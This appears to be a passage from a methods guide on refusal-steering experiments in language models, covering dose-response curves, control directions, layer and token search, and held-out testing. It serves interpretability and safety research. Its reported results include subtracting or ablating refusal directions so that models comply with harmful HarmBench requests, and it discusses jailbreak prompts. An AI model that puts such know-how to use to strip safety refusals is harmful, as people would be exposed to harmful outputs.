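Joad and colleagues found the same pattern when they steered along vectors for different kinds of refusal. The vectors had nearly identical effects at the one high strength used for the main results. At moderate strengths, vectors from safety and content-policy refusals raised refusals more steeply than vectors from refusals about missing abilities or vague requests.

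How the vector compares with its controls also depends on the steering strength. When Kazei subtracted the probe direction at 1.2×, 23 of 30 refusals became wrong answers, and one of his three random directions did the same to 16. At 0.3×, the probe direction turned 16 refusals into wrong answers, while each control direction left at least 29 of the 30 in place. Someone who tested only the higher strength with that one random direction would have concluded that the probe direction had little more effect than a random one.

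Researchers have to sweep steering strengths because they can't calculate a good one in advance. *What Can We Actually Steer?* tested whether the distance between the positive and negative activations predicted how well a vector worked, and found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviors.

### What to measure at each strength

A useful curve includes zero and several steering strengths of each sign, all measured on the same prompts. Small strengths are needed to estimate the slope, and larger ones show where the effect levels off and where the text becomes incoherent.

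The strengths should be in units that allow comparison, such as multiples of the typical activation length. Kazei's largest coefficients were 3,000 for Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 for Gemma 2 2B and 300 for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama's coefficient was the smallest, but that setting was about 8 times the length of Llama's activations, while the Qwen setting was only 1.8 times the length of Qwen's. Multiples of the vector itself can also mislead. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026), a study of which training data yield the best refusal vectors, points out that longer vectors look more efficient on that scale for reasons unrelated to their direction.

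Control directions need to be tested at every strength, because their effects may not change smoothly. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activation within a plane instead of adding a vector, so the dose is an angle. It repeated the rotation in random planes, and the response in Qwen2.5-3B was erratic, with spikes at some angles. A control tested at only one angle could have landed on a spike or missed them all.

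Each point on a curve also needs a coherence score and a 95% confidence interval. With 30 prompts, a refusal rate of 50% has an interval of roughly 33% to 67%, so small bumps may be sampling noise. Plots should show the interval over prompts separately from the spread over control directions.

Testing many strengths gives every direction more chances to succeed, so a steering vector scored at its best strength needs controls scored the same way. Bodin and colleagues counted a prompt as flipped if any strength produced the intended answer in intact text. By that measure, a single random direction in Tülu 3 8B, an open model based on Llama 3.1, flipped 12% of harmful prompts to compliance and 25% of harmless ones to refusal. The vector built from all their datasets flipped 95% and nearly 100%, respectively.

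### Opposite effects from opposite signs

Let $f(c)$ be the average refusal score when a researcher adds $c\,v$ to the activation, where $v$ has length one. Let $g$ be the gradient of the score, meaning the vector of its rates of change along each coordinate of the activation. For small $c$,

$$f(c) \approx f(0) + c\,g^{\top}v$$

Replacing $c$ with $-c$ reverses the change for any $v$, whatever it represents, unless $v$ is exactly perpendicular to $g$. A random direction almost never is, so it too will raise refusals slightly with one sign and lower them with the other.

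The sign of a random direction is arbitrary, whereas researchers predict in advance which sign of a steering vector will raise refusals. A correct prediction is some evidence, but the same prediction about a random direction would be right half the time.

The size of the slope is much more informative. It equals $\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $g$. For random directions in $d$ dimensions, the slopes average zero and have a standard deviation of $\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. A researcher can estimate each slope from runs at a small strength of each sign,

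$$\text{slope} \approx \frac{f(c)-f(-c)}{2c}$$

and rank the steering vector's slope among those of the control directions.

In the sycophancy audit described in the previous section, subtracting the vector had nearly the opposite effect of adding it, and the vector's cosine with the gradient was .154. The typical magnitude for a random direction in that model is about .014, so the vector's slope was about 11 times as steep as a typical random direction's, which is much stronger evidence for the direction than the reversal was.

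A steep slope with the predicted sign doesn't establish which concept a direction represents, as Kazei's optimized direction shows. He trained it only to make the model's first token a refusal opener, such as the "As" in "As of my knowledge cutoff". When he added it at 0.3×, 30% of wrong answers became refusals. When he subtracted it at the same strength, 77% of refusals became wrong answers, compared with 53% for the probe direction. The training objective didn't include uncertainty or missing knowledge, yet the direction induced and removed refusals at least as well as one fitted to the model's own refusals.

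### The signed and unsigned parts

At larger strengths, reversing the vector no longer simply reverses the effect. We can split the response into a part that changes sign with the vector and a part that doesn't:

$$S(c) = \frac{f(c)-f(-c)}{2}, \qquad U(c) = \frac{f(c)+f(-c)}{2} - f(0)$$

The two parts add up to the observed changes, since $f(c) = f(0)+S(c)+U(c)$ and $f(-c) = f(0)-S(c)+U(c)$.

Suppose a model refuses 50% of a set of prompts without steering, 60% when we add a vector and 20% when we subtract it. Compared with the unsteered model, subtraction changes the refusal rate by 30 points, three times as much as addition does. The signed part of the effect is $(60-20)/2 = 20$ points, and the unsigned part is $(60+20)/2 - 50 = -10$ points. So the signed part raises refusals by 20 points when we add the vector and lowers them by 20 when we subtract it, while the unsigned part lowers them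 by 10 points in both cases.

The unsigned part is harder to measure because it also depends on the unsteered rate. If each of the three rates came from a separate sample of 100 prompts, the standard error would be about 3 points for the signed part and 6 for the unsigned part. The interval for the unsigned part would run from about −22 to 2. Using the same prompts for all three runs and calculating both parts for each prompt usually gives a more precise estimate.

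The two parts grow at different rates. Carrying the approximation one term further gives

$$f(c) \approx f(0) + c\,g^{\top}v + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\,v^{\top}Kv$$

where $K$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. The linear term is the signed part, and the quadratic term is the unsigned part. Doubling a small strength therefore doubles the signed part but quadruples the unsigned part. A study that turns up the strength to get a more visible effect also raises the share of it that has nothing to do with which way the vector points.

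Kazei tested a refusal direction, scaled to about 8 times the activation length, on 12 questions that Llama 3.2 3B had answered wrongly. Adding the direction turned 9 of the 12 answers into refusals, and subtracting it turned 10 into refusals. The result from adding it is therefore weaker support for the direction than it would seem on its own. The table splits these results and two others from the same study, using the rate of replies that the judge model labeled refusals.

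| Model and questions | Strength | Unsteered | Added | Subtracted | Signed part | Unsigned part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 30 refused and 30 answered wrongly | 0.3× | 50% | 57% | 20% | +18 | −12 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30 answered wrongly | 6× | 0% | 87% | 40% | +23 | +63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 12 answered wrongly | 8× | 0% | 75% | 83% | −4 | +79 |

Kazei attributes the Llama result to the strength of the steering. The model's usual refusal openings disappeared with either sign, and the replies became shorter, but the judge classified them as refusals.

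An unsigned part isn't always a sign of damage, though. The Qwen row has an unsigned part of −12 points, close to the invented example, but the control directions left nearly all refusals in place at that strength, so general disturbance can't explain the drop. The drop probably occurs because removing a refusal is easier than creating one in this model, since many replies that open with a hedge still give an answer. To interpret an unsigned part, researchers should compare it with the unsigned parts of control directions.

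Experimenters should also check which prompts change. Kazei steered Qwen on 30 questions it had answered wrongly, using a direction that separates correct answers from other replies. At the largest strength, 17% became correct when he added the direction and 17% when he subtracted it, so the signed part of the effect was zero. Across six strengths, only 10 of the 30 questions ever became correct, and one did so every time. The model was already close to the right answer on these questions, so any push could make it answer correctly. Someone who had only added the direction might have claimed that it made the model more accurate.

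### Floors and ceilings

A refusal rate that starts at 0% or 100% can move only one way, as discussed in the section on random directions. This also affects the split into signed and unsigned parts. If a model refuses none of the prompts without steering, then $U(c) - S(c) = f(-c)$, which can't be negative, so the unsigned part will be at least as large as the signed part even if the vector works perfectly. The Gemma and Llama rows in the table both start at zero, so this floor partly explains their large unsigned parts. For such data, the clearest warning is the effect of subtraction by itself, because subtracting a refusal direction should not raise refusals from 0% to 40%.

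The floor also distorts results when the starting rate is only close to zero. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives an S-shaped curve for the probability of the target concept as steering strength increases, so the same increase in strength has less effect near the ends of the curve than in the middle. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of refusing by 2, and reversing its sign lowers them by 2. Starting from 50%, the refusal probability goes to 88% or 12%, giving a signed part of 38 points and no unsigned part. Starting from 5%, it goes to 28% or 0.7%, giving a signed part of about 14 points and an unsigned part of about 9, although the effect on the log-odds is symmetric.

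Bodin and colleagues' data show how much the starting point matters. They added one vector at the same strength to three sets of 100 harmless prompts in Tülu 3 8B:

| Prompts | Refused without steering | Refused with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, everyday requests | 1% | 3% |
| XSTest, innocent requests that look unsafe | 16% | 55% |
| OR-Bench, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 46% | 95% |

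On Alpaca alone, the vector would seem to have almost no effect at this strength, but at three times the strength the model refused 99% of the same prompts. Testing only on Alpaca can also hide a control's effect. With a random direction, the Alpaca refusal rate stayed at 1% at every tabulated strength, but the XSTest rate rose from 16% to as much as 24%. That rise may be noise, since it comes from 100 prompts and a single random direction, but a real effect of that size would be hard to detect on Alpaca.

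In that study, the researchers subtracted each vector only on harmful prompts and added it only on harmless ones. This measures how far a vector can change behavior in the useful direction on each set, but the effect can't be split into signed and unsigned parts because that requires testing both signs on the same prompts.

Borderline prompts, which the model refuses about as often as it answers, let the refusal rate move in either direction. Joad and colleagues balanced their test set so that the refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts both started at 50%. This lets the overall rates rise or fall, but it doesn't ensure that individual prompts are borderline, because a set can also reach 50% by combining prompts the model firmly refuses with prompts it firmly answers. A random direction might then turn equal numbers of refusals into answers and answers into refusals, leaving the overall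 rate unchanged. Reporting results separately by the model's original response, as Kazei did, reveals these changes.

The refusal margin also helps because it has no floor or ceiling, but it reflects only the opening of a reply. Here are Kazei's results for the probe direction on the questions that Qwen had answered wrongly:

| | −1.2× | −0.3× | 0 | +0.3× | +0.9× | +1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
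| Opens like a refusal | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Judged a refusal | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |

The opening rate keeps rising to 100%, but the rate of full refusals stops at 30%. More strength would probably not raise it. When Kazei forced the first token to be "As" without steering, 37% of the replies became refusals, which is close to the steered rate given a sample of 30. At high strengths, steering seems to determine the first word, and the model's ordinary text generation determines the rest. A curve based on the margin alone would suggest nearly complete control over refusals.

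### Why curves turn back

Curves often reverse beyond some steering strength because the model stops producing usable text. Bodin and colleagues subtracted a refusal vector from Tülu 3 8B on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public test set. They recorded the share of degenerate replies, meaning replies that repeated themselves or ended in a loop. The strengths below are in the paper's units.

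| Strength subtracted | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal vector: complied | 10% | 38% | 79% | 91% | 62% | 26% |
| Refusal vector: degenerate | 0% | 1% | 0% | 27% | 78% | 100% |
| Random direction: complied | 4% | 5% | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Random direction: degenerate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34% |

Without steering, the model complied with 3% of the prompts. When the model was steered with the refusal vector, compliance peaked at a strength of 8 and then fell. At a strength of 12, every reply was degenerate, so the fall doesn't mean that the model went back to refusing.

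The peak is partly unreliable. At a strength of 8, 91% of replies counted as compliance and 27% as degenerate, so at least 18% counted as both. Bodin and colleagues therefore mark as inadmissible any strength at which more than 10% of replies are degenerate. The highest strength in the table that passes is 6, with 79% compliance.

The two directions can also be compared at similar rates of degenerate replies. At a strength of 12, the random direction made 34% of replies degenerate, slightly more than the refusal vector did at 8, but compliance was 5%, compared with 91% for the refusal vector. In this model, making replies degenerate didn't by itself produce compliance with these prompts. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful prompts, the same random direction raised compliance from 1% to 12% at its highest strength, with 25% of replies degenerate. The group ran only one random direction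 per model, so we can't tell from these figures how a typical one behaves.

The shape of the curve also depends on where the vector is added. Kazei added the Qwen vector after the last layer, where only the final rescaling and the conversion into probabilities remain. As the strength grows, the first-token probabilities approach those that the vector would produce alone, so the curve for refusal openings levels off. In Gemma, he added the vector at layer 19, and the later layers processed an activation unlike any they normally receive. The refusal rate on wrongly answered questions reached 87% at a strength of about 6 times the activation length, then fell to 67% at 12 times and 57% at 25 times.

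A repeat of the Gemma experiment used lower strengths. At about 0.3×, the refusal direction turned 30% of the wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 7% for two random directions. At 0.9×, the refusal direction's rate was 40%, and the highest random rate was 20%. The refusal direction does have a specific effect in Gemma, but the original range of strengths was poorly suited to detecting it.

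### When random directions break refusals

Some studies report that random directions leave refusals alone, and others that they break them. Differences in dose can account for much of this.

In Kazei's Qwen experiment, the random directions removed almost no refusals at 0.3× the activation's length, but at 1.2× one of the three removed more than half. Adding a random direction rotates the activation by about 17 degrees at 0.3× and 50 degrees at 1.2×. Above 1×, the added vector is longer than the activation itself, so the control contributes more to what the model processes than the prompt does. Kazei concludes that above this strength the vector's size alone can change the model's behavior, and he limits his main claims to strengths of 1× or below.

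Staying below the activation length isn't always safe, however. Kazei's control directions still produced refusal openings there on up to 40% of the wrongly answered questions, compared with 10% without steering, and up to 13% of the replies were full refusals. Korznikov and colleagues also steered below the activation length (at 0.75×), and their random directions made Llama comply with 4.6% of harmful requests. But their dose was probably much larger than Kazei's, because they added the vector at a middle layer and at nearly every token, whereas Kazei added it once, at the last token of the prompt.

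The reports also disagree less than their wording suggests. If a random direction had a 4.6% chance of breaking each refusal, it would break at most one of 30 about 60% of the time. So a small study could easily find that a random direction "does nothing" at a dose where a test of 1,000 directions on 100 prompts would show a clear effect. The two studies also involve different kinds of refusal, since Kazei's are about missing knowledge and the other study's are about harm.

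Running every random direction with both signs would help explain why some refusals break. Some prompts may be so close to the boundary between refusing and complying that a slight push against refusal is enough (see the section on random directions). In that case, a direction that breaks a refusal when added should usually leave it intact when subtracted. If both signs break the same refusals, the size of the disturbance is the more likely cause.

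## Choosing layer, token position and strength, and testing on held-out prompts

The controls described so far start from a finished steering vector. Researchers usually choose that vector by searching over many layers and token positions, which gives it an advantage over random and shuffled directions chosen without such a search.

A refusal study involves at least seven choices:

- the layer the vector comes from
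- the token whose activations the researcher averages
- the layer or layers where the researcher intervenes
- the tokens that receive the intervention
- the strength and sign
- the prompts that build, select and test the vector
- the judge or score

Choosing among 32 layers, 5 token positions, 5 strengths and 2 judges already gives 1,600 versions of one experiment, and the paper may report only one of them.

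### How the 2024 experiment chose its vectors

The appendix to the 2024 experiment gives the whole selection procedure. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction, so Arditi and colleagues had 160 candidates for that model. They ran each one on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts and computed three scores:

1. The bypass score is the average refusal margin on the harmful prompts when they ablate the candidate.
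2. The induce score is the average refusal margin on the harmless prompts when they add the candidate.
3. The KL score measures how far ablating the candidate shifts next-token probabilities on the harmless prompts.

They kept the candidate with the lowest bypass score among those that came from the first 80% of the layers and had an induce score above 0 and a KL score below 0.1. They excluded later layers because a vector close to the model's output could stop refusals just by keeping the model from writing "I" or "As", without affecting whatever led it to refuse.

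The selected vector came from the last token of the template in nine of the 13 models, from the fifth-to-last in three, and from the second-to-last in one. Its depth ranged from 26% of the way through Llama-2 70B to 78% of the way through Qwen 72B. Yi 6B and Yi 34B are closely related and use the same template, but the selected vector came from the fifth-to-last token in Yi 6B and the last token in Yi 34B.

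Some of the selected vectors barely qualified. Llama-3 70B's vector had an induce score of 0.126, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 53%, while Llama-3 8B's scored 7.7. A different sample of 32 harmless prompts could have disqualified the 70B vector and led the search to select another.

The filters also affect what the results can support, because a candidate could be selected only if ablating it removed refusals and adding it produced them. Testing on new prompts shows that this two-way effect carries over to them. But to judge how unusual such a vector is, a reader would need to know how many of the 160 candidates met both conditions.

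The group also filtered its validation and test sets, removing harmful prompts with a refusal margin below 0 and harmless prompts with a margin above 0. The results therefore describe requests that the model already handled as its developers intended. The filter excluded harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake, which are among the most useful prompts for distinguishing harmfulness from refusal.

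### Selecting by activations instead of replies

The bypass and induce scores depend on a list of tokens that open a refusal, so they can fail on a model that declines in other words. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, proposed a selection method that ignores the model's output. They also start from five token positions at every layer. For each candidate, they add the vector on harmless prompts and check whether the activations come to resemble those on harmful prompts. Then they ablate it on harmful prompts and check for the reverse:

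$$\text{score} = \cos(\bar a_{+}, \bar b) + \cos(\bar a, \bar b_{-})$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average activation on harmless prompts, $\bar b$ is the average activation on harmful prompts, $+$ means addition and $-$ means ablation. The group measures the similarity at the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless activations differ most and keeps the candidate with the highest score.

Across eight models, vectors chosen this way steered refusals about as well as those chosen from output tokens, but the methods often gave different vectors for the same model. Each entry in the table below gives the token position, counted back from the end of the prompt, and the layer. The affine variant of ablation sets the component along the direction to its average on harmless prompts instead of to zero.

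| Model | Output tokens, ablation | COSMIC, ablation | Output tokens, affine | COSMIC, affine | By hand, affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | −5, 12 | −1, 11 | −1, 11 | −1, 12 | −1, 15 |
| Gemma 7B | −1, 14 | −4, 14 | −1, 14 | −1, 18 | −1, 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1, 15 | −1, 15 | −1, 15 | −4, 19 | not run |

A phrase like "the refusal direction of Llama-3 8B" could therefore refer to at least four different vectors. However, the first column supports the reliability of the 2024 procedure. Siu and colleagues reran it with their own samples of 180 training and 100 validation prompts and got the same position and layer as the original study in both Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B. This agreement would be unlikely if the original result had been due to luck on 32 prompts.

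A good selection score doesn't guarantee an effect on behavior. In Gemma-2 27B, a vector from layer 0 had the highest COSMIC score for ordinary ablation. On the test prompts, ablating it produced a harmful compliance rate of 0.00, and adding it made the model refuse only a few percent of harmless requests.

Siu and colleagues also found a systematic false positive. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity score for four of the five token positions peaked between layers 25 and 35, but the score for the last token rose sharply again in later layers. They think this is because the last token is right next to the first word of the reply, where they measure the similarity. Adding a difference-in-means vector closes the gap between the harmful and harmless averages at the point of addition, whether or not later layers use the information. They therefore discard last-token candidates from layers deeper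 than the typical peak of the other four positions.

One of its tests separates the effect of the prompts used to build a vector from the effect of those used to select it. The group used a system prompt that told each model to refuse everything. When they used it only during selection, the search ended at the same layer and token position as before in 10 of 12 cases. When they also used it while building the vectors, the results changed a lot, in both directions. In Qwen2.5 72B, ablation produced 17% harmful compliance, compared with 89% when the system prompt was used only during selection. In Llama 3.1 8B, it produced 84% instead of 63%.

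### Searching over strength as well

Many studies choose the strength in the same search. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of five steering methods, searches every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth and, for methods that add a vector, whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3. It discards settings with a KL divergence above 0.1 on everyday prompts and keeps the remaining setting with the best validation score.

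For a model with 32 layers, that gives about 9 settings for ablation and 54 for addition, excluding the coefficient of zero. Additive methods therefore get six times as many tries, which will inflate their validation scores more and make it unfair to compare those scores across methods.

A researcher who correctly predicts which sign of the coefficient raises refusals has some evidence for the vector, as the section on dose-response curves explained. If the search includes negative coefficients and keeps whichever sign works better, the sign no longer provides this evidence, because it is a result of the search.

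Using the KL filter has large effects. When Siu and colleagues removed it, steering became more effective against refusals and hallucinations, but unintended changes in other behaviors often more than doubled. A study that filters its steering vector should apply the same filter to its controls.

### Choosing the layer from the training activations

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested a cheaper approach that needs no steered runs to rank the layers. At each layer, they project the activations of the positive and negative training examples onto the difference-in-means line and measure how well the two groups separate:

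$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}(P^+) - \text{mean}(P^-)|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{var}(P^+) + \text{var}(P^-)\big)}}$$

where $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the positions of the two groups along the line. A $d'$ of 2 means that the averages are two standard deviations apart.

Ranking layers by $d'$ was compared with a full search over 22 layers and five strengths (110 runs) for five behaviors in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. None of the behaviors was refusal. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ took five runs and achieved a median of 83% of the gain available at the best layer. Trying the top three layers and keeping the best took 15 runs and raised the median to 97%. The test sets had only 50 questions, so individual results are noisy. For sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, steering at the top-ranked layer scored slightly below the unsteered model.

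A high $d'$ is not by itself evidence that the labels mean anything, because the same activations define the line and measure the separation. Suppose the labels are random, there are $n$ examples in each group, and the activations vary equally in $D$ directions with standard deviation $\sigma$. Chance alone then puts the two averages about $\sigma\sqrt{2D/n}$ apart, and the examples spread around them by $\sigma$ along the line, so

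$$d' \approx \sqrt{\frac{2D}{n}}$$

With $D = 100$ and $n = 128$, random labels would give a $d'$ of about 1.25. Computing $d'$ on activations not used to build the vector removes this bias.

### Token position can decide whether steering works

In the same study, steering results depended heavily on token position. For free-form replies, Hundia and colleagues built vectors from the average over all tokens of a reply, from the last token of the reply, and from the last token of the prompt. They scored steered replies from 0 to 1 for how strongly they showed the target behavior. The second column below gives one of the starkest cases, steering Llama toward hallucination. The other columns give the median share of the best layer's gain across all behaviors and models.

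| Where the activations come from | Llama, hallucination score at the best layer | Gain at the layer with the highest $d'$ | Gain at the best of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the reply | 0.98 | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.97 | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the reply | 0.39 | 33% | 90% |

The unsteered score was about 0.26. Averaging over the replies gave a vector that worked almost perfectly, but someone who tried only the last token of the same replies would have concluded that Llama has no strong direction for this behavior.

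The prompt-token vectors are harder to compare with the other two because they also come from different text. The group built them from prompts with opposite system instructions, but built the reply vectors without system instructions.

Failing to steer refusal from one token position is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a usable direction. Researchers also have a reason to search over positions, but that search creates the problem discussed in the next two subsections.

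### How much the winner is inflated

Suppose a model refuses every harmful prompt without steering, and 160 candidate vectors all have the same true effect: each turns 10% of refusals into answers. A researcher tests them on 32 prompts and keeps the best. The standard error of each measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{32}} \approx 0.053$$

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of 160 lies on average about 2.67 standard errors above the mean. The winner therefore appears to have an effect of

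$$0.10 + 2.67 \times 0.053 \approx 0.24$$

or 24%, although no candidate is any better than the others. An exact calculation with whole numbers of prompts gives about 26%, since low rates vary more upward than downward.

In practice the errors aren't independent. The same 32 prompts test every candidate, and vectors from neighboring layers tend to be similar, so they succeed and fail on the same prompts. If every pair of candidates has errors with correlation $\rho$, each error splits into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. Only the second part helps one candidate beat the others, so the inflation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$:

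| Correlation between errors | Apparent effect of the winner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 1 | 10% |

The estimate can be inaccurate even when the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.9, the shared part still has a standard error of about five points, so all 160 candidates may look too strong, or all may look too weak.

The inflation is also a smaller share of the result when the candidates' true effects differ. If those effects average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner on 32 prompts will appear to have an effect of about 64%. Its true effect will be about 51%, so most of its lead over the average is real. Refusal is probably closer to this case, since the search ended at the same layer in two separate studies.

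Testing on held-out prompts removes the inflation that comes from picking the best candidate. Arditi and colleagues reported their main results on held-out prompts, so picking the best of 160 candidates doesn't explain the large effects they found. But if a researcher looks at the test results, changes the layer and tests again on the same prompts, those prompts become a second validation set.

### Giving every control the same search

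Testing on held-out prompts still leaves the comparison with the controls unfair, because the best of 160 vectors may really be stronger than a typical vector, even if the labels used to build it were meaningless.

The invented example in the section on random directions shows the size of this advantage. Random directions there reduced refusals by 6.6 out of 100 on average, and their true effects had a standard deviation of 5.7. If someone drew 160 such directions and could identify the strongest, it would reduce refusals by about $6.6 + 2.67 \times 5.7 \approx 22$ out of 100. A test on new prompts would show about the same reduction, because the effect is real. The vector would probably rank near the top when compared with 20 ordinary random directions, even though it doesn't represent anything.

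The remedy is to search on behalf of every control:

1. Build a complete family of control candidates, one for each layer and position in the original search, and scale each to the same dose as the real candidate from that place.
2. Apply the same filters and score, on the same validation prompts, and keep the family's winner.
3. Repeat this for $B$ families.
4. Test the real winner and all $B$ control winners once, on prompts that nobody has used before.

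If $k$ control winners do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is again $(1+k)/(B+1)$. The ranking is fair because the real vector and the controls went through the same procedure.

For the shuffled-label control, the researcher shuffles the prompts' labels once per family and uses them to rebuild the vectors at all layers and positions. This preserves the similarity between neighboring layers. Independent random directions don't have that similarity, so a random family contains more distinct candidates and makes a slightly stricter control. The search over a shuffled family may favor whichever candidate kept the most of the real vector (see the section on shuffled labels), so the researcher should report each winner's cosine with the real vector.

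Some control families will contain no candidate that passes the filters. The researcher should decide in advance to rank these families at the bottom, because dropping them would leave only the strongest controls.

Repeating the search for 99 families takes considerable compute but is feasible. The 2024 procedure needs 96 steered passes per candidate, so a family of 160 candidates needs about 15,000 passes and 99 families would need around 1.5 million. Arditi and colleagues' search took about an hour for their largest models, so 99 families would take about four days on the same hardware. Smaller models would need less time, and 19 families are enough for a p-value of .05.

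Choosing the layer by $d'$ would let researchers run matched controls with far fewer steered runs. They could find each shuffled vector's best layer from activations already stored, and would need steered runs only to choose the strength. With the settings of *Sweep Less, Steer More*, 99 controls would need 495 runs instead of 10,890.

A researcher can also avoid the search by fixing the layer, position and strength beforehand, for example from a pilot on different prompts. The controls then need no search either. But the fixed setting may work poorly for the model under study, so a null result would be weak evidence against an effect.

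### Selecting for balance and then citing it

Some selection rules themselves produce the pattern that a researcher might later present as evidence. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three models with vectors for corrigibility (accepting human correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. According to their appendix, they tried every layer and chose the one with the most balanced effect in both directions, but another passage describes it as the layer with the strongest effect. Either rule is reasonable for their purpose, which was to reduce the vectors' side effects on safety.

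If a vector was chosen for balance, its symmetrical curve is weak evidence that it captures a concept. A vector's effect has a signed part, which reverses when the vector is reversed, and an unsigned part, which doesn't. Suppose the unsigned part varies around zero across 32 layers, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Its size would be about 8 points at a typical layer but only about 0.4 points at the layer where it is smallest. Someone who picked that layer would see an almost perfectly symmetrical curve just because they had selected for it.

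An outcome not used in the selection gives a fairer test. Li and Kasneci also measured how often the steered models gave harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, with one automated method of writing such prompts, adding the vectors raised the rate by 14.3 points on average, and subtracting them raised it by 12.7. Only 0.8 points of that effect depend on the sign, and the other 13.5 don't. Llama's rates started at 4.7% or lower, so they had little room to fall, but this can't explain why subtraction raised them. In the two Qwen models, the effect mostly reversed with the sign.

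A researcher who picks a layer for its balance and also uses that balance as evidence needs to apply the same selection rule to the controls. This means picking the most balanced layer separately for each family of random or shuffled vectors. The real vector then needs to have a larger signed effect than the controls on new prompts.

### How different the held-out prompts should be

Held-out prompts can still be very similar to the prompts used to build the vector, and the more similar they are, the less evidence a successful test gives that the vector works on other kinds of prompts.

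The easiest test uses new prompts from the same source. The COSMIC study, for example, divided one pool of harmful prompts and one pool of harmless prompts into training, validation and test sets, with 512 of each kind for testing. This test shows whether the result depended on particular prompts, but not whether it depends on something all prompts in the pool share, such as a house style.

Held-out prompts from a new source are a harder test than held-out prompts from the same source as the training set. In the 2024 experiment, the harmful training prompts came from three collections, the validation prompts from a fourth (HarmBench), and the main test prompts from a fifth (JailbreakBench). The harmless prompts all came from Alpaca. The ablation result therefore passed a stricter test than the addition result, which was tested on harmless prompts.

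A harder test uses a new kind of request. JailbreakBench has ten categories of harm, so a researcher could build and select a vector without any fraud prompts and then test it on fraud. If the vector works as well on fraud as on the other categories, it probably reflects something shared across categories.

The context around the request can also change. Arditi and colleagues tested a permanent version of the ablation on 159 HarmBench prompts, with and without each model's default system prompt. Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of the harmful requests without its system prompt and 22.6% with it. Qwen 7B complied with 74.8% without and 79.2% with. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but the group's further analysis suggests that this difference doesn't fully explain the results. Anyone who had tested Llama-2 only without its system prompt would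 have greatly overestimated how much refusal depends on the one direction.

Li and Kasneci used a similar grading for their repair method. They trained it on plain harmful prompts and three fixed jailbreak templates, and the safety improvements carried over to three attack methods that were not in the training data.

Hundia and colleagues cite *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) for the finding that steering can have unintended effects on a model's robustness even when it achieves its target. Tests under changed conditions therefore need to cover both refusals and the behaviors that steering was supposed to leave alone.

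### Duplicate prompts

Collections of harmful prompts contain many versions of the same request. One prompt may ask for a phishing email and another for a message that tricks people into revealing their passwords. All three refusal studies in this section removed prompts that overlapped between their sets, but a filter that removes only identical text would keep both.

The harm from a duplicate depends on where it appears. For difference-in-means vectors, overlap between the training and test prompts is often a minor problem, because each example contributes little to the average. In the invented pairs from the section on shuffled labels, each difference has a shared component of 3 and a component of 4 unique to that pair. The dot product of a training pair's difference with the average over $n$ pairs is $3^2 + 4^2/n$, where the second term is present only because the pair was included in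 the average. That term adds 1.4% with 128 pairs and 15% with 12. *SteeringSafety* notes that published steering studies have used as few as 12 prompts and as many as 1,000.

Overlap between the validation and test prompts is more serious, because some of the chance error that made the winner look best is then repeated in the test. In the example with 160 equally effective candidates, the winner's measured effect was 24%, but its true effect was 10%. If half the test prompts were paraphrases of validation prompts, and the model responded to each paraphrase as it did to the original, the test would show an effect of about 17%.

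Duplicates within the test set make the results look more precise than they are. If 100 prompts consist of 20 requests in five wordings each, and the model always either refuses or answers all five wordings of a request, the standard error of a 50% refusal rate is 11 percentage points instead of 5. The solution to all three problems is to group prompts by what they ask for, put each group entirely into one set, and calculate uncertainty over groups.

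### Harmless prompts on the same topics

Testing on a new source of harmful prompts won't help if they differ from the harmless prompts in the same way as the old ones. Arditi and colleagues print a sample of their training prompts. The harmful ones include requests about trespassing, phishing and computer viruses, while the harmless ones include requests to analyze the syntax of a sentence, list two benefits of going to college and write a Memorial Day speech. A vector for the topic of crime would separate these sets very well, and it would also separate JailbreakBench from Alpaca.

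Matched harmless prompts break this link by keeping the topic and changing only whether the request is harmful, as the mirrored prompts in the section on shuffled labels do. For example, "How do I open the lock on my neighbor's shed?" becomes "How do I open the lock on my own shed?"

With three sets of prompts, a researcher can separate the two components. Suppose everyday prompts have the average activation $m$, matched harmless prompts have $m + t$, where $t$ is the effect of the topic, and harmful prompts have $m + t + h$, where $h$ is the effect of harm. Then:

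- harmful minus everyday gives $t + h$, the usual refusal direction
- matched minus everyday gives $t$
- harmful minus matched gives $h$

If $t$ and $h$ were perpendicular, with lengths 4 and 3, the usual vector would have length 5. Its cosine would be 0.8 with the topic direction and 0.6 with the harm direction, so a vector labeled "harm" would mostly represent the topic.

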